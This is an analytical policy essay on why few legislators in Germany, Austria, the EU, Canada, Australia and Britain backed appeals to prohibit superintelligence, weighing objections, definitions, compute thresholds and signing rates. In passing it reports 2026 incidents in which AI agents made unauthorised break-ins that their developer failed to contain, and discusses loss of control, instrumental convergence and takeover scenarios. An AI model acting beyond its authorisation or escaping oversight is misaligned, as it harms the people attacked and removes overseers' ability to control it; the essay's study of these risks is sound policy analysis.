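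His group did not adopt the moratorium in its next motion on AI, or at least the official summary does not mention one. The Bundestag first debated that motion on 13 November 2026. According to the Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) (Debate on the safety of artificial intelligence), the Greens wanted:

- binding safety requirements for AI that acts autonomously or develops itself or other AI systems;
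- an examination of how to interrupt such systems in an emergency and shut them down safely;
- mandatory investigation and disclosure of serious incidents;
- liability rules that cover providers and their executives;
- more staff, money and equipment for the federal cybersecurity office, and an independent and capable safety institute.

The first of these brings the Greens closest to Leahy, who wants a treaty to restrict AI that develops other AI systems. The Greens would instead make developers meet requirements before or while they build such AI.

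The Greens, an opposition group, no longer found the AI Act sufficient but still thought mostly in its terms. Their motion asked the government to work for common standards and independent oversight at European and international level, where most binding rules on models would have to be made. The Bundestag referred the motion to its committees without deciding on it.

### What members tell voters

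A website run by PauseAI's German branch has collected statements from people who favour limits on AI. A copy of PauseAI's *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern* (We can still prevent losing control of AI) includes three statements in German, without the speakers' names. They read like politicians' replies to voters, but they can't be counted as legislators' answers without knowing who wrote them.

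All three answers are narrower than PauseAI's demand. One speaker supports international red lines, a ban on autonomous weapons and global safety standards, and wants Germany to contribute research on control and transparency rules for especially capable models. Another wants binding international agreements to prevent a race between states to build the most capable AI. Such agreements could lead to limits on development, though the speaker also mentions ethical principles for *using* AI.

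The third speaker wants European and global red lines for applications that create fundamental risks to safety or human rights. The speaker's examples are autonomous weapons without real human control, mass manipulation of behaviour and "system architectures that cannot be controlled". Campaigners could read the last example as a ban on superintelligence, but the speaker may have meant something much more ordinary.

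PauseAI prints these statements among much stronger ones in English, including a suggestion to ban autonomous systems with abilities beyond GPT-4. A visitor who reads quickly could think the German speakers want to stop development, though they don't say so.

Abgeordnetenwatch, a site where the public can question politicians, is the natural place to look for members' named answers, but none about superintelligence has been found there. In *Was wollen Sie mithilfe von Agentic AI an Regierung und Verwaltung verändern* (What do you want to change in government and administration with the help of agentic AI), a voter asked Anna Lührmann, a Green member, how AI agents could improve public services. The voter assumed that the government was adopting AI too slowly, and Lührmann had not yet replied.

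Even a voter who follows the campaigners' advice might not ask about a ban. The online guide *Make your voice heard on AI Safety* suggests asking members to support a national AI risk strategy or adequate resources for oversight. A member could agree to both and mention the AI Act without saying whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence.

The German positions can be sorted into the four kinds of answer, although most of them were not replies to a campaign's request.

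| Kind of answer | German examples | Part played by the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsing a prohibition | Mieves | None in the text he endorsed |
| Relying on existing law | The government in July 2025; the Greens in October 2025 and July 2026 | Main safeguard, and the government's reason for planning no national rules |
| Narrower or temporary limits | Lauterbach; von Notz; the Greens in November 2026; the unnamed speakers on PauseAI's site | Little or none; they want new limits or international rules |
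| Declining or giving no public answer | Nearly all other members | Unknown |

Lauterbach and von Notz only partly fit the third row. Both would restrict development or new products more broadly than red lines would, but neither asked for a lasting ban on superintelligence. Jarzombek is also hard to place, because he wanted global standards while his government relied on the Act.

### Austria and the other national parliaments

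Austria's parliament received a warning about existential risk years before the campaigns began. Since 2018 its technology-monitoring programme, run by outside research institutes, has offered members a two-page briefing called *Existenzielle Risiken von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Existential risks from artificial intelligence), which the researchers updated in November 2022. The briefing explains that AI systems form their own models of the world from huge quantities of data. It warns that within a few years they could learn so much, so quickly, that controlling them might seem impossible for individuals and governments.

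The researchers asked what AI systems would be able to do, what goals they would follow and how they would affect people and society. They did not recommend a ban or any other law. Their evidence looks dated, since it came largely from computers winning at Go, poker and television quizzes. Still, the briefing shows that Austrian legislators had access to information on the subject before any campaigner could have emailed them about it.

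In November 2026 the Austrian Greens raised the more basic problem that Austria still had no AI supervisory authority, though the AI Act had required each member state to designate one by August 2025. In Grüner Klub im Parlament's *Streit um Prölls KI-Einsatz lenkt vom Wesentlichen ab* (2026) (Row over Pröll's use of AI distracts from what matters), Süleyman Zorba, the party's digital spokesman, demanded that the government set one up at once. He was responding to a dispute over whether a junior minister, Alexander Pröll, had used AI to write his policy agenda.

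Zorba's complaint shows a weakness in pointing to existing law, because Austrians had no authority to complain to about deepfakes or chatbots that broke the Act's new transparency rules. It is less relevant to superintelligence, since the Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models for the whole EU, whether or not Austria has its own authority. Zorba also raised data centres, farmland, electricity and water, but not extinction or loss of control.

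The number of legislators in France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy, Ireland and the Nordic countries who backed the appeals is best treated as unknown rather than zero. Germany was the only EU country where ControlAI reported having staff by March 2026, so it had probably not approached legislators elsewhere in the EU as systematically. Any of them could have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which is open to everyone, without their parliament recording it.

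## Reasons given against a prohibition, and the replies

Few of the legislators who declined to back a prohibition have explained why. The fullest arguments against one come from scientists, researchers and governments, some of whom were addressing a different question. Legislators could use these arguments to defend a refusal, but the arguments do not show why any particular legislator refused.

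### Speculation and marketing

In May 2025 European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU budget that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, the expected date had been around 2050. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked for the source of the new date in a freedom of information request. Combs (2025), in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, reported that the Commission had relied on statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

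On 10 November the group published an open letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. The 73 signatories came from Europe, the UK and North America (MLex, *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement*, 2025). A week later there were more than 200, according to two of them, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. The letter calls the executives' claims about superintelligence "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives and not rigorous science". All three executives sell AI or the chips it runs on, and a forecast of human-level AI next year helps them to raise money. A Commission spokesperson gave a much milder account than von der Leyen had, saying that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI next year, only noting faster progress than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ, *Scientists call on EU Commission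 President to withdraw AI comment*).

The scientists were objecting to a budget speech, not to the call for a ban that the Future of Life Institute had published 19 days earlier. Shrishak and Birhane mainly complain that hype makes governments buy too much AI, and they cite the EU's plan to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. A campaigner for prohibition could agree with much of this. But ControlAI's own statement cites company heads, and a legislator can fairly argue that if their word is too weak to justify building data centres, it is also too weak to justify a worldwide ban.

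Researchers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology have made a more thorough case, which addresses the arguments rather than the motives behind them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched two databases of peer-reviewed research in September 2024 and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, of which they analysed 81 after removing duplicates and papers that did not fit. Many of the papers assumed that machines would become conscious or develop a will of their own as algorithms improved, without showing how. Artificial general intelligence was "notoriously ill-defined". Estimates of probability were very common, and the reviewers think they make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money or politics that any future AI depends on. The reviewers conclude that these existential-risk scenarios are closer to "wishful worries" than to futures that policymakers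 must prioritise.

This criticism is strong against the academic papers but weaker against the campaigners. García Martínez tells parliamentarians that a dangerous system need not be conscious. The papers are wrong to neglect material limits, but those limits help the case for a ban, because governments can more easily control a technology that needs scarce chips and enormous data centres. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it is poor. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases leave out some of the views in the field, and they searched them well before the incidents of 2026.

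The Karlsruhe researchers treated the technical question as open. ITAS's *Existential risk of AI*, a call for proposals due in March 2025, offered up to €70,000 for an expert assessment that would separate verified knowledge, well-founded assumptions and conjecture. The assessment was to cover which of the dangerous capabilities existing systems already had, and the evidence on "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that a system pursuing almost any goal will try to preserve itself and acquire resources. Germany's research ministry funded the project and was therefore paying to examine a hypothesis on which the campaigners' fear of losing control depends heavily.

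The security incidents of 2026, above all the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, have weakened the claim that AI companies' warnings are marketing. OpenAI apologised for its products before a parliamentary committee in Sydney, which a company is unlikely to do as advertising. Warnings also come from people who have no products to sell. In late 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. In it, the institute warned that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", as LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction* reports.

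The incidents show that existing systems can carry out unauthorised operations against real targets, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them or to notice. Anyone who now took the dismissive tone of the November 2025 letter would have to account for that. The incidents do not show that any system outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks, nor is there any report that the agents kept running after their developers tried to stop them. The argument from a break-in to extinction still depends on the premise that control will become harder as systems become more capable, and that people will not solve the problem in time. The incidents make that premise more plausible, but overpowering humanity would be far harder than breaking into a website.

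Miotti (2026) replies in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. He has a point about timing, since treaties take years. But anyone who calls an event a "warning shot" assumes that something worse is coming, which sceptics doubt.

Some company heads have begun asking for restraint. Amodei has argued that developers should deliberately pace the growth of AI's capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk have agreed with him, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026). A sceptic could answer that market leaders often benefit from rules that slow everyone down. Asking who profits from a claim is a sensible first check, but doubters can have commercial ties too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential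 risk*, count Nick Clegg, a former senior executive at Meta, among the critics of the existential-risk argument.

### Present harms and competitiveness

Legislators have made this objection themselves. Michael Barrett told a Canadian committee that deepfakes of children and chatbots that encourage suicide might have to come first. Scientists made a similar point in November 2025 in the announcement of their letter, *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, which lists discrimination, privacy violations, and psychological and environmental harms that citizens already face. Bareis and colleagues add that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves less for other futures and for present problems.

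An older essay, Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, goes further, arguing that a rogue AI would run into many physical limits and that researchers working on tangible problems will reach "natural checkpoints" at which they can also reduce the risk of extinction. If so, a legislator who focuses on present harms loses little even if the danger is real. But the argument depends on reaching those checkpoints while people can still act on them, and Leahy worries that recursive self-improvement might prevent this.

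One philosophical reply is that concerns about everyday harms and existential risk overlap. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms gradually weaken society until some shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. A legislator who works on everyday harms may therefore also be reducing existential risk. This removes much of the conflict between the two concerns, but it only partly helps the campaigners. If civilisation is more likely to end by accumulation, a ban on superintelligence would not address the more likely kind of catastrophe.

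The more practical reply is that parliaments can address present harms and superintelligence at the same time. The EU has legislated against non-consensual AI-generated intimate images, and its Code of Practice covers loss of control. People who support a ban can also support using existing law. Stuart Russell, who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, also joined Yoshua Bengio and several MEPs in asking the Commission to make full use of its AI Act powers over the most capable models, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia. Negotiating a treaty would take officials far more time than signing a statement, but diplomats would do most of that work, and few of them would otherwise be drafting rules on deepfakes.

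People who object to a ban on grounds of competitiveness often disagree with those who are worried about present harms. Data centres consumed 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Shrishak and Birhane oppose building many more, while those who fear that Europe is falling behind want more built. A legislator who uses both arguments against a ban will have to choose between them when a developer applies to build another data centre.

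Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, argued at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" inhibits competition, entrenches the leading companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He compared AI to nuclear power, whose promise he thinks went unrealised for decades, whereas campaigners usually compare it to nuclear weapons. Kratsios has a point that fear can hold back a useful technology. But governments have been able to treat reactors and bombs differently, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which PauseAI takes as its model, exists partly to let countries have nuclear power without nuclear weapons.

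Campaigners reply that a ban on superintelligence would not affect today's AI products. Gabriel Alfour added in Ottawa that no country would lose anything by forgoing a system it could not control. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, disagrees. LBC quotes him as "incredibly worried" about extinction, but he thinks the long-term solution is to build AI in Britain, shaped by British values. Alfour would reply that a superintelligence built in Britain would be just as hard to control. His reply works only if governments can define superintelligence in a way that lets them forbid it without also restricting the large computers that ordinary AI companies use.

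### Defining what to ban

No legislator in these parliaments is known to have declined such an appeal because superintelligence is hard to define, although Abdelhaq Sari asked witnesses what they meant by "halt". *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, makes that objection more fully, arguing that the law can't easily specify in computational terms how closely a machine may resemble a human mind. It grants that a pre-emptive ban has moral clarity, but calls it a legalised "Butlerian Jihad", a comparison Senator Paula Simons also used in Ottawa, and warns that prohibition may drive the work underground or offshore.

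The October 2025 statement defines superintelligence by comparing a system's capabilities with human performance. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that this standard changes, because people with better tools and education can do more. It also suggests that a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, presumably because no single person is an expert in everything. The October 2025 definition would not cover this system, because it would not outperform the experts.

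More precise tests exist. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes comparing a system with teams of human experts on several families of tasks. For each family, the margin is

m = (q_A − q_H) / σ

where q_A is the system's average score, q_H is the experts' average score, and σ is the standard error of the difference. To get σ, the tester divides the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences by the square root of the number of tasks. The system passes if m reaches a threshold, for example 2, which corresponds to about 95 per cent confidence.

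Suppose a system beats the experts by an average of three points, with a standard deviation of ten. On 100 tasks, the standard error σ is 1, so the lead m is 3 standard errors and the system passes. On 25 tasks, σ is 2, so m is 1.5 and the system fails. A company facing a ban would therefore want a short test, while its regulator would want a long one. With enough tasks, even a trivial lead would count as superhuman. The proposal also requires continuing self-improvement and near-maximum scores for "embodiment", roughly the ability to act in the physical world. A system that excelled at science and hacking but controlled robots poorly might therefore escape the ban. Regulators can also run the test only on a finished system, which is too late if the law is meant to prevent one from being built.

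ControlAI's Canadian statement defines superintelligence by its effects, such as escaping human oversight. These effects are hard to check in advance, and a company can sincerely deny that its project would have them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes Microsoft's "Humanist Superintelligence", which the company presents as advanced AI kept to a clear purpose "in service of people". Microsoft could say that such a system would never escape oversight and that the ban therefore would not cover it. A regulator would then have to prove the company wrong about a system that did not yet exist.

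Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure, and inspectors can check it before training ends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends a computing threshold as a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk. The threshold would soon be too high, because better algorithms let developers build the same capabilities with fewer operations. The paper therefore proposes combining a definition based on computing with one based on capability. When tests show that a model matches an earlier level of performance with less computing, officials would lower the threshold accordingly. The tests would be used only to adjust the limit, so they would not have to detect superintelligence.

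*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also calls superintelligence a "moving target". It warns that a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to find other methods that the definition doesn't cover. The treaty would therefore require monitoring of any chip cluster that could be used to train or run AI and is more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a standard chip for training AI. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about 50 years to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk.

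So the objection holds against a one-sentence law, but not against a treaty with measurable limits that officials can revise. The EU took much the same approach in the AI Act, without waiting for an agreed definition of intelligence. The drawback is that a limit as low as 16 chips would bring many universities and ordinary businesses under supervision. Even if they could carry on with their work, this makes the competitiveness objection harder to dismiss. Legislators can sign a campaign's statement of principle without deciding where to set the limit, but they should expect to be asked about it.

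### Countries without leading developers

Members of both chambers of Canada's Parliament, including Senator Duncan Wilson, doubted that a ban would work if other countries did not join. Kratsios gave them more reason for doubt when he said in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local, because people in different countries have different needs, and that centralised control in the name of safety risks tyranny. Donald Trump told the United Nations much the same in September.

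Governments can protect their citizens from some AI risks without American help. When a journalist asked whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, Narayan called them "an important part of the toolkit", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. That is a good answer about cyber defence, because better security makes a hospital safer whatever American companies do. It does not apply to a ban, because if superintelligence is as dangerous as campaigners believe, Belgians gain nothing from a Belgian prohibition while a company in California continues to develop it.

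Maxime Fournes of PauseAI gave MEPs the fullest reply later that February. According to PauseAI, he cited the Paris climate agreement, which he said countries had built despite years of American resistance. He told them that "American administrations change", so the framework "must be ready when they do."

His history is only partly right. The United States never ratified the earlier Kyoto Protocol, but Barack Obama's administration helped negotiate the Paris Agreement and joined it. Trump has since withdrawn twice, and the agreement has survived both times, which supports the point about being ready. The comparison is weaker on what an incomplete agreement achieves. When France cuts its emissions, the climate benefits a little even if the United States does nothing, whereas one developer outside a ban could defeat its purpose. The Paris Agreement also attracted nearly every country partly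 by letting each set its own target, which a prohibition can't do.

Fournes also cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which he said had changed practices worldwide without American participation. The comparison holds well for products. The GDPR binds foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and many complied because they wanted European customers and could keep their businesses. A ban would require the leading AI developers to give up their main ambition, which is far more to demand in return for access to the same market. It also would not cover a company that kept its superintelligence in-house, a gap that already limits the AI Act.

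His third example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced AI chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands makes them, using optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. "This is not leverage we need to create – it already exists," Fournes said. Kratsios inadvertently supported his point in New Delhi when he conceded that complete technological self-containment is "unrealistic for any country", which includes the United States.

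The leverage exists, but the MEPs present did not have it, because EU law leaves licensing decisions for exports of this kind to national governments. The decision on ASML's machines therefore belongs mainly to the Dutch government. Germany has less control than Fournes's example suggests, because Zeiss ships its optics to ASML within the EU, where goods mostly move freely. A campaigner who wants to use this leverage would do better to approach members of the Dutch parliament, whose views on a prohibition are largely unknown.

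The United States also has some control over the machines, because they contain American technology. From 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to sell its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. This shows that export controls can keep the machines from a major power. But the Netherlands was acting with the United States, and using the controls against it would be far harder. Chipmakers in Taiwan, where Nvidia has most of its advanced chips made, would be among the first harmed. Refusing to sell new machines would slow the race over years, because chips already in data centres would keep working. Refusing to service existing machines would work faster.

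The United States could also retaliate with export controls on AI models, like those it imposed in June 2026. Britain regained access to the latest American models only after Narayan lobbied for it, LBC reports. The Dutch could ask for something less drastic than a halt, such as making licences conditional on chipmakers reporting who buys their most powerful chips. That would help inspectors verify a future treaty, and Washington might tolerate it more readily.

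Middle powers can also convene negotiations. In September 2026, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a ban and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). His government rejected the ban, but Burnham later said he wanted Britain to use the presidency to lead on internationally recognised guardrails.

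The United States may be easier to bring into such talks than Kratsios's speech suggests. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the US joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China and the EU, in signing the New Delhi summit's declaration, after refusing to sign the one in Paris a year earlier. This is evidence that the US government will still talk, but very weak evidence that it would accept a ban, because a summit declaration commits a government to much less than a treaty with inspectors would.

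## Why few legislators signed

Most of the legislators who ignored the appeals left no record of their reasons, so the best evidence comes from comparing parliaments. The comparison is rough because different groups approached the four parliaments below with different texts at different times, and the campaigners supply most of the figures.

| Parliament | Seats | Legislators briefed | Public supporters | Text | Date | Who reports it |
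|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, both chambers | 448 | More than 120 | 33 (7.4%), including 21 Bloc MPs | Canadian campaign statement | June 2026 | ControlAI (Bloc number inferred) |
| Australia, both federal chambers | 226 | Unknown | 1 to 5 (0.4–2.2%) | *Statement on Superintelligence* | December 2025 | PauseAI Australia |
| Germany, Bundestag | 630 | No separate figure | 1 (0.16%) | German campaign statement | April 2026 | ControlAI |
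| European Parliament | 720 | Unknown | None confirmed | *Statement on Superintelligence* | October 2026 | Nobody publishes a count |

The number of German members briefed can only be estimated. In March 2026 Miotti wrote that ControlAI had gone "from ~50 to 100+ lawmakers briefed" in Canada and Germany. This is almost certainly a joint total, because ControlAI had then briefed 279 people worldwide, more than 150 of them in Britain, which leaves too few for 100 in each country. lgonza credits the Canadian campaign with 89 briefings in about six months. If that figure dates from roughly the same time, Germany accounted for perhaps one or two dozen.

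### Working out a Canadian rate

Canada's 33 supporters at the launch held 7.4 per cent of the 448 seats in both chambers. This share reflects the campaign's reach rather than its persuasiveness, because ControlAI had briefed only a little over a quarter of Parliament. Even if everyone it briefed had signed, the share would have been low.

The same 33 supporters are equal to at most 27.5 per cent of the 120 or more legislators briefed. But 21 of them came from the Bloc's party endorsement, and it is unclear how many of those 21 had attended a briefing. The other 12 hold 2.7 per cent of all seats and are equal to at most 10 per cent of the number briefed.

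The 10 per cent figure may be too low, because it excludes the Bloc's MPs from the supporters but still counts any who attended a briefing among those briefed. If all 21 Bloc MPs had attended, the other 12 signatures would have come from about 99 people, or 12 per cent. The rate for individual signatures was therefore probably about 10 to 12 per cent, assuming all 12 signatories had met the campaigners.

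Even this rate is only a rough measure of the pitch's success. Some of the people briefed were probably still deciding, and three more senators signed within two weeks. A minister who attended could hardly have signed without contradicting the government. Legislators who accept a meeting about human extinction are also likely more receptive than those who ignore the invitation, so the same pitch would probably do worse with the rest of Parliament.

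### The British comparison

ControlAI claims much better results in Britain, where Miotti says about half of the lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. lgonza puts the rate at 48.5 per cent and says ControlAI counts only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, excluding anyone who signed by email.

This definition is sensible and makes a large difference. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 British supporters and had held a little over 160 meetings. Dividing supporters by meetings would give 78 per cent. At the stricter rate, 160 meetings would have produced fewer than 80 signatures, so more than 40 supporters probably signed in some other way. Canada's 27.5 per cent is also a crude ratio of supporters to meetings.

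The early British campaign is a fairer comparison for Canada. In May 2025, after just over 70 briefings, García Martínez had persuaded about one in three of the legislators briefed. The overall rate had reached 48.5 per cent a year later, so roughly 60 per cent of the later meetings must have succeeded.

García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first signatures were the hardest to get because early supporters took a bigger risk. Support then grew steadily until the campaign had 40 to 50 names, after which supporters began introducing their colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. Canada had only 15 individual signatories by 19 June, so its signing rate may rise if it follows the same pattern.

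The British statement also asks only for binding regulation, and ControlAI's polling with YouGov found that 79 per cent of the British public wanted an AI regulator. British MPs who signed were asking ministers to keep a popular promise, while Canadian MPs who signed were asking for a worldwide prohibition that no Canadian government had proposed. The share of British MPs who signed is therefore a poor guide to how many legislators would support a ban.

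lgonza and a co-author assessed the British campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. They compared it with eight other British campaigns and found that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on EU membership, recruited 87 MPs in about a year. Zero Hour, which wants a climate and nature bill, averaged about 45 parliamentarians a year. ControlAI had roughly three people briefing parliamentarians, so each of them brought in about 31 supporters a year.

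Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data on its own campaign and commented on the draft. The writers declare this conflict of interest and say they published the assessment openly so that others could criticise it.

lgonza's measure favours young campaigns. An older organisation has usually signed up the easiest people already, so dividing its supporters by 15 or 40 years makes it look slow. But lgonza compared ControlAI with well-known and relatively successful organisations, which should have made ControlAI look worse. ControlAI probably did recruit unusually quickly. The further conclusion, that funding it is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction, needs much more evidence. lgonza concedes that signatures are not policy, and that some parliamentarians might have reached the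 same view without a briefing.

By the same measure, the Canadian campaign did about half as well as the British one. Its single staff member gained 12 individual supporters in about nine months, or 16 a year. Counting the Bloc would raise the rate to 44 a year, well above the British figure, so the comparison depends on one party's decision.

### Less campaigning

If campaigning were the main cause, more legislators would sign where campaigners held more briefings, and those who attended a briefing would sign at similar rates everywhere.

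The ranking of the four parliaments by number of supporters fits well with the amount of campaigning in each. Canada had by far the most known briefings and has the most supporters. Australia, where two volunteers run the campaign, has between one and five supporters. ControlAI reports no campaign aimed at the European Parliament. In Germany, one supporter from one or two dozen briefings would be a rate of about 4 to 8 per cent, not far below Canada's 10 to 12. But one more signature would double the German rate, so this is only weak evidence that briefings worked about as well in both countries.

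ControlAI thinks it mainly lacks money. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour estimate in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that about $50 million a year would give the organization "a concrete chance" of achieving an international prohibition within a few years. The paper is an appeal to donors, so its emphasis on funding as the main constraint is unsurprising. The estimate also assumes that legislators who have not yet met ControlAI will respond roughly as the earlier ones did.

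Opponents also campaign. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies over five quarters, compared with about one for ControlAI. The figures are not directly comparable, because companies mostly seek out ministers while ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. Without similar counts for Canada, Australia and Germany, it is unclear whether corporate lobbying was heavier in the countries with fewer signatures.

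A lack of campaigning cannot explain why most of the Canadian legislators who attended a briefing did not sign. Even if all 33 supporters were briefed, at least 87 other legislators were too and had not endorsed the statement by its launch.

### A stronger demand

Some legislators who would support regulation will not support a ban, so a stronger text should get fewer signatures within the same parliament.

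Legislators seem more willing to sign weaker demands than a call for prohibition. Forty-five MEPs signed a letter asking for a committee on AI, but none is confirmed to have signed the call for a prohibition. In Britain, 125 parliamentarians backed binding regulation by May 2026, and more than 70 asked the prime minister to support a ban on superintelligence that September. The ban attracted a little over half as many supporters, and the difference might have been larger if OpenAI's agents had not broken into Hugging Face in the meantime.

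British legislators also came to the idea of a ban gradually. García Martínez says ControlAI first asked them to acknowledge the problem, then turned to prohibition as they understood it better. Canadian legislators had no milder national statement to sign first. Some of those who declined in June might have agreed to regulation first and accepted a ban a year later.

The strength of the demand helps to explain why few legislators signed anywhere, but some other factor must account for most of the variation between countries. Campaigners in both Canada and Australia asked for a prohibition, and Canada had more supporters although its text is, if anything, the stricter of the two. The German text is nearly the same as the Canadian one and attracted one member of the Bundestag.

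### An existing law to point to

The obvious difference between Canada and the European Union is that the EU has the AI Act. If such a law determined whether legislators signed, those in Germany and the European Parliament would sign rarely, and those in Canada and Australia more often.

Australia, unlike Canada, does not fit this explanation. It had no comparable law when its campaigners asked for signatures, yet at most 2.2 per cent of its federal legislators signed. The industry minister answered the campaigners' petition by pointing to voluntary measures, so politicians can evidently decline without a statute to cite.

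Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, cited funding and planned rules when asked about AI safety. In September 2026, he was asked in front of an audience in Montreal whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he replied, according to CityNews, and he pointed to the country's AI Safety Institute, which had received $50 million in the national strategy. A week later, reporters asked whether Canada was leading international efforts on AI safety. Karadeglija reports that Solomon cited planned rules for chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. Germany is helping to fund that work, so politicians in both countries can cite it.

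An existing law could still make it easier for legislators to refuse an appeal. The German government answered a question about a moratorium by describing the Act. A paper published by the Bundestag also calls the Act a great opportunity for Germany, because businesses need clear and reliable rules. A member who defends the Act for that reason may think a further prohibition would threaten the certainty the Act was supposed to provide. However, these documents show what ministers thought and what one paper argued, not why more than 600 members of the Bundestag stayed silent.

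The effect of having a general AI law is hard to separate from that of campaigning, because ControlAI held most of its briefings in Britain and Canada, neither of which has such a law. Both explanations predict high uptake there and low uptake in the EU. Australia had neither a law nor a well-staffed campaign, so its low uptake favours the campaigning explanation. One country with such a small campaign is not much evidence, but it rules out the claim that legislators sign whenever they have no such law to cite.

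### Party discipline and divided powers

Legislators may also decline to sign because their party would object. If so, ministers should be the least likely to sign, and independents and members of appointed chambers should be more likely to. Members of the same party might also sign in large groups or not at all.

Canada fits fairly well with the explanation that party discipline and ministerial office discourage legislators from signing. By 19 June, nearly 7 per cent of senators had signed, compared with 2.3 per cent of MPs who signed as individuals. No sitting minister had signed, but three former ministers had. But the Bloc Québécois brought in 21 MPs at once, so party discipline can also increase the number of signatures.

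The only identified Australian federal signatory, David Pocock, is an independent, which also fits the pattern. One name is too little to confirm it, and the four other politicians could belong to any party. The only German supporter, Matthias David Mieves, belongs to a governing party, which is mild evidence against it.

The British figures are weak evidence for the same conclusion as the Canadian ones. In Britain, 42 per cent of García Martínez's introductory briefings were with MPs, but MPs made up only about 37 per cent of ControlAI's supporters. ControlAI features Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, as a supporter. García Martínez found that a lawmaker's party mattered less in meetings than, for example, a background in computer science or an interest in problems that require coordination, such as climate change.

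European legislators might also not sign because the EU and its member states share power over AI. The Bundestag cannot simply add a German ban to the AI Act, and MEPs cannot introduce a ban themselves, so members of each parliament can say that the decision belongs elsewhere. If this were the main reason, legislators in Canada and Australia would have signed more often, because their parliaments do not share power over AI with an organisation like the EU. Canadian legislators did sign more often, but Australia is again an exception.

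The British campaign provides better evidence against this explanation. Thirty-two of its 125 supporters sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no power over defence or foreign policy. These legislatures together had 279 seats at the time, so about 11 per cent of their members had signed. At Westminster, which has those powers, the share seems to have been nearer 7 per cent. Having little power may make signing easier, because nobody will ask the signatory to carry out the demand. The Bloc, which will never form a federal government, is in much the same position.

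The division of powers is also a poor reason to reject the texts. ControlAI wants governments to negotiate, and a member of the Bundestag can urge the German government to do so without claiming authority over the AI market.

### Doubt about the risk

Legislators may have declined because they did not believe the warning. If so, many would refuse even after a good briefing, whether or not their country had an AI law, and support would rise after events that made the danger more believable.

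Doubt about the danger could explain why most legislators in Canada and Australia stayed silent. But it would explain the difference between the two countries only if Australian legislators were much more sceptical, and there is no evidence of that. Two of them, Julian Hill and Andrew Leigh, spoke publicly about existential danger without asking for a ban.

García Martínez came across several kinds of doubt in Britain. A parliamentary staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A parliamentarian assumed that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would stop it. Better evidence about what AI systems can do might change the staffer's mind, but it would not necessarily persuade the parliamentarian, who trusted boards to step in.

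Others accepted that there was a problem but thought governments could not solve it. Some asked García Martínez how anyone could manage something so powerful when they had not even been able to remove videos of suicides from the internet. She replied that this was a reason to act before companies released the technology. That is a fair argument for acting early, but it gives a pessimist little reason to think a ban would work.

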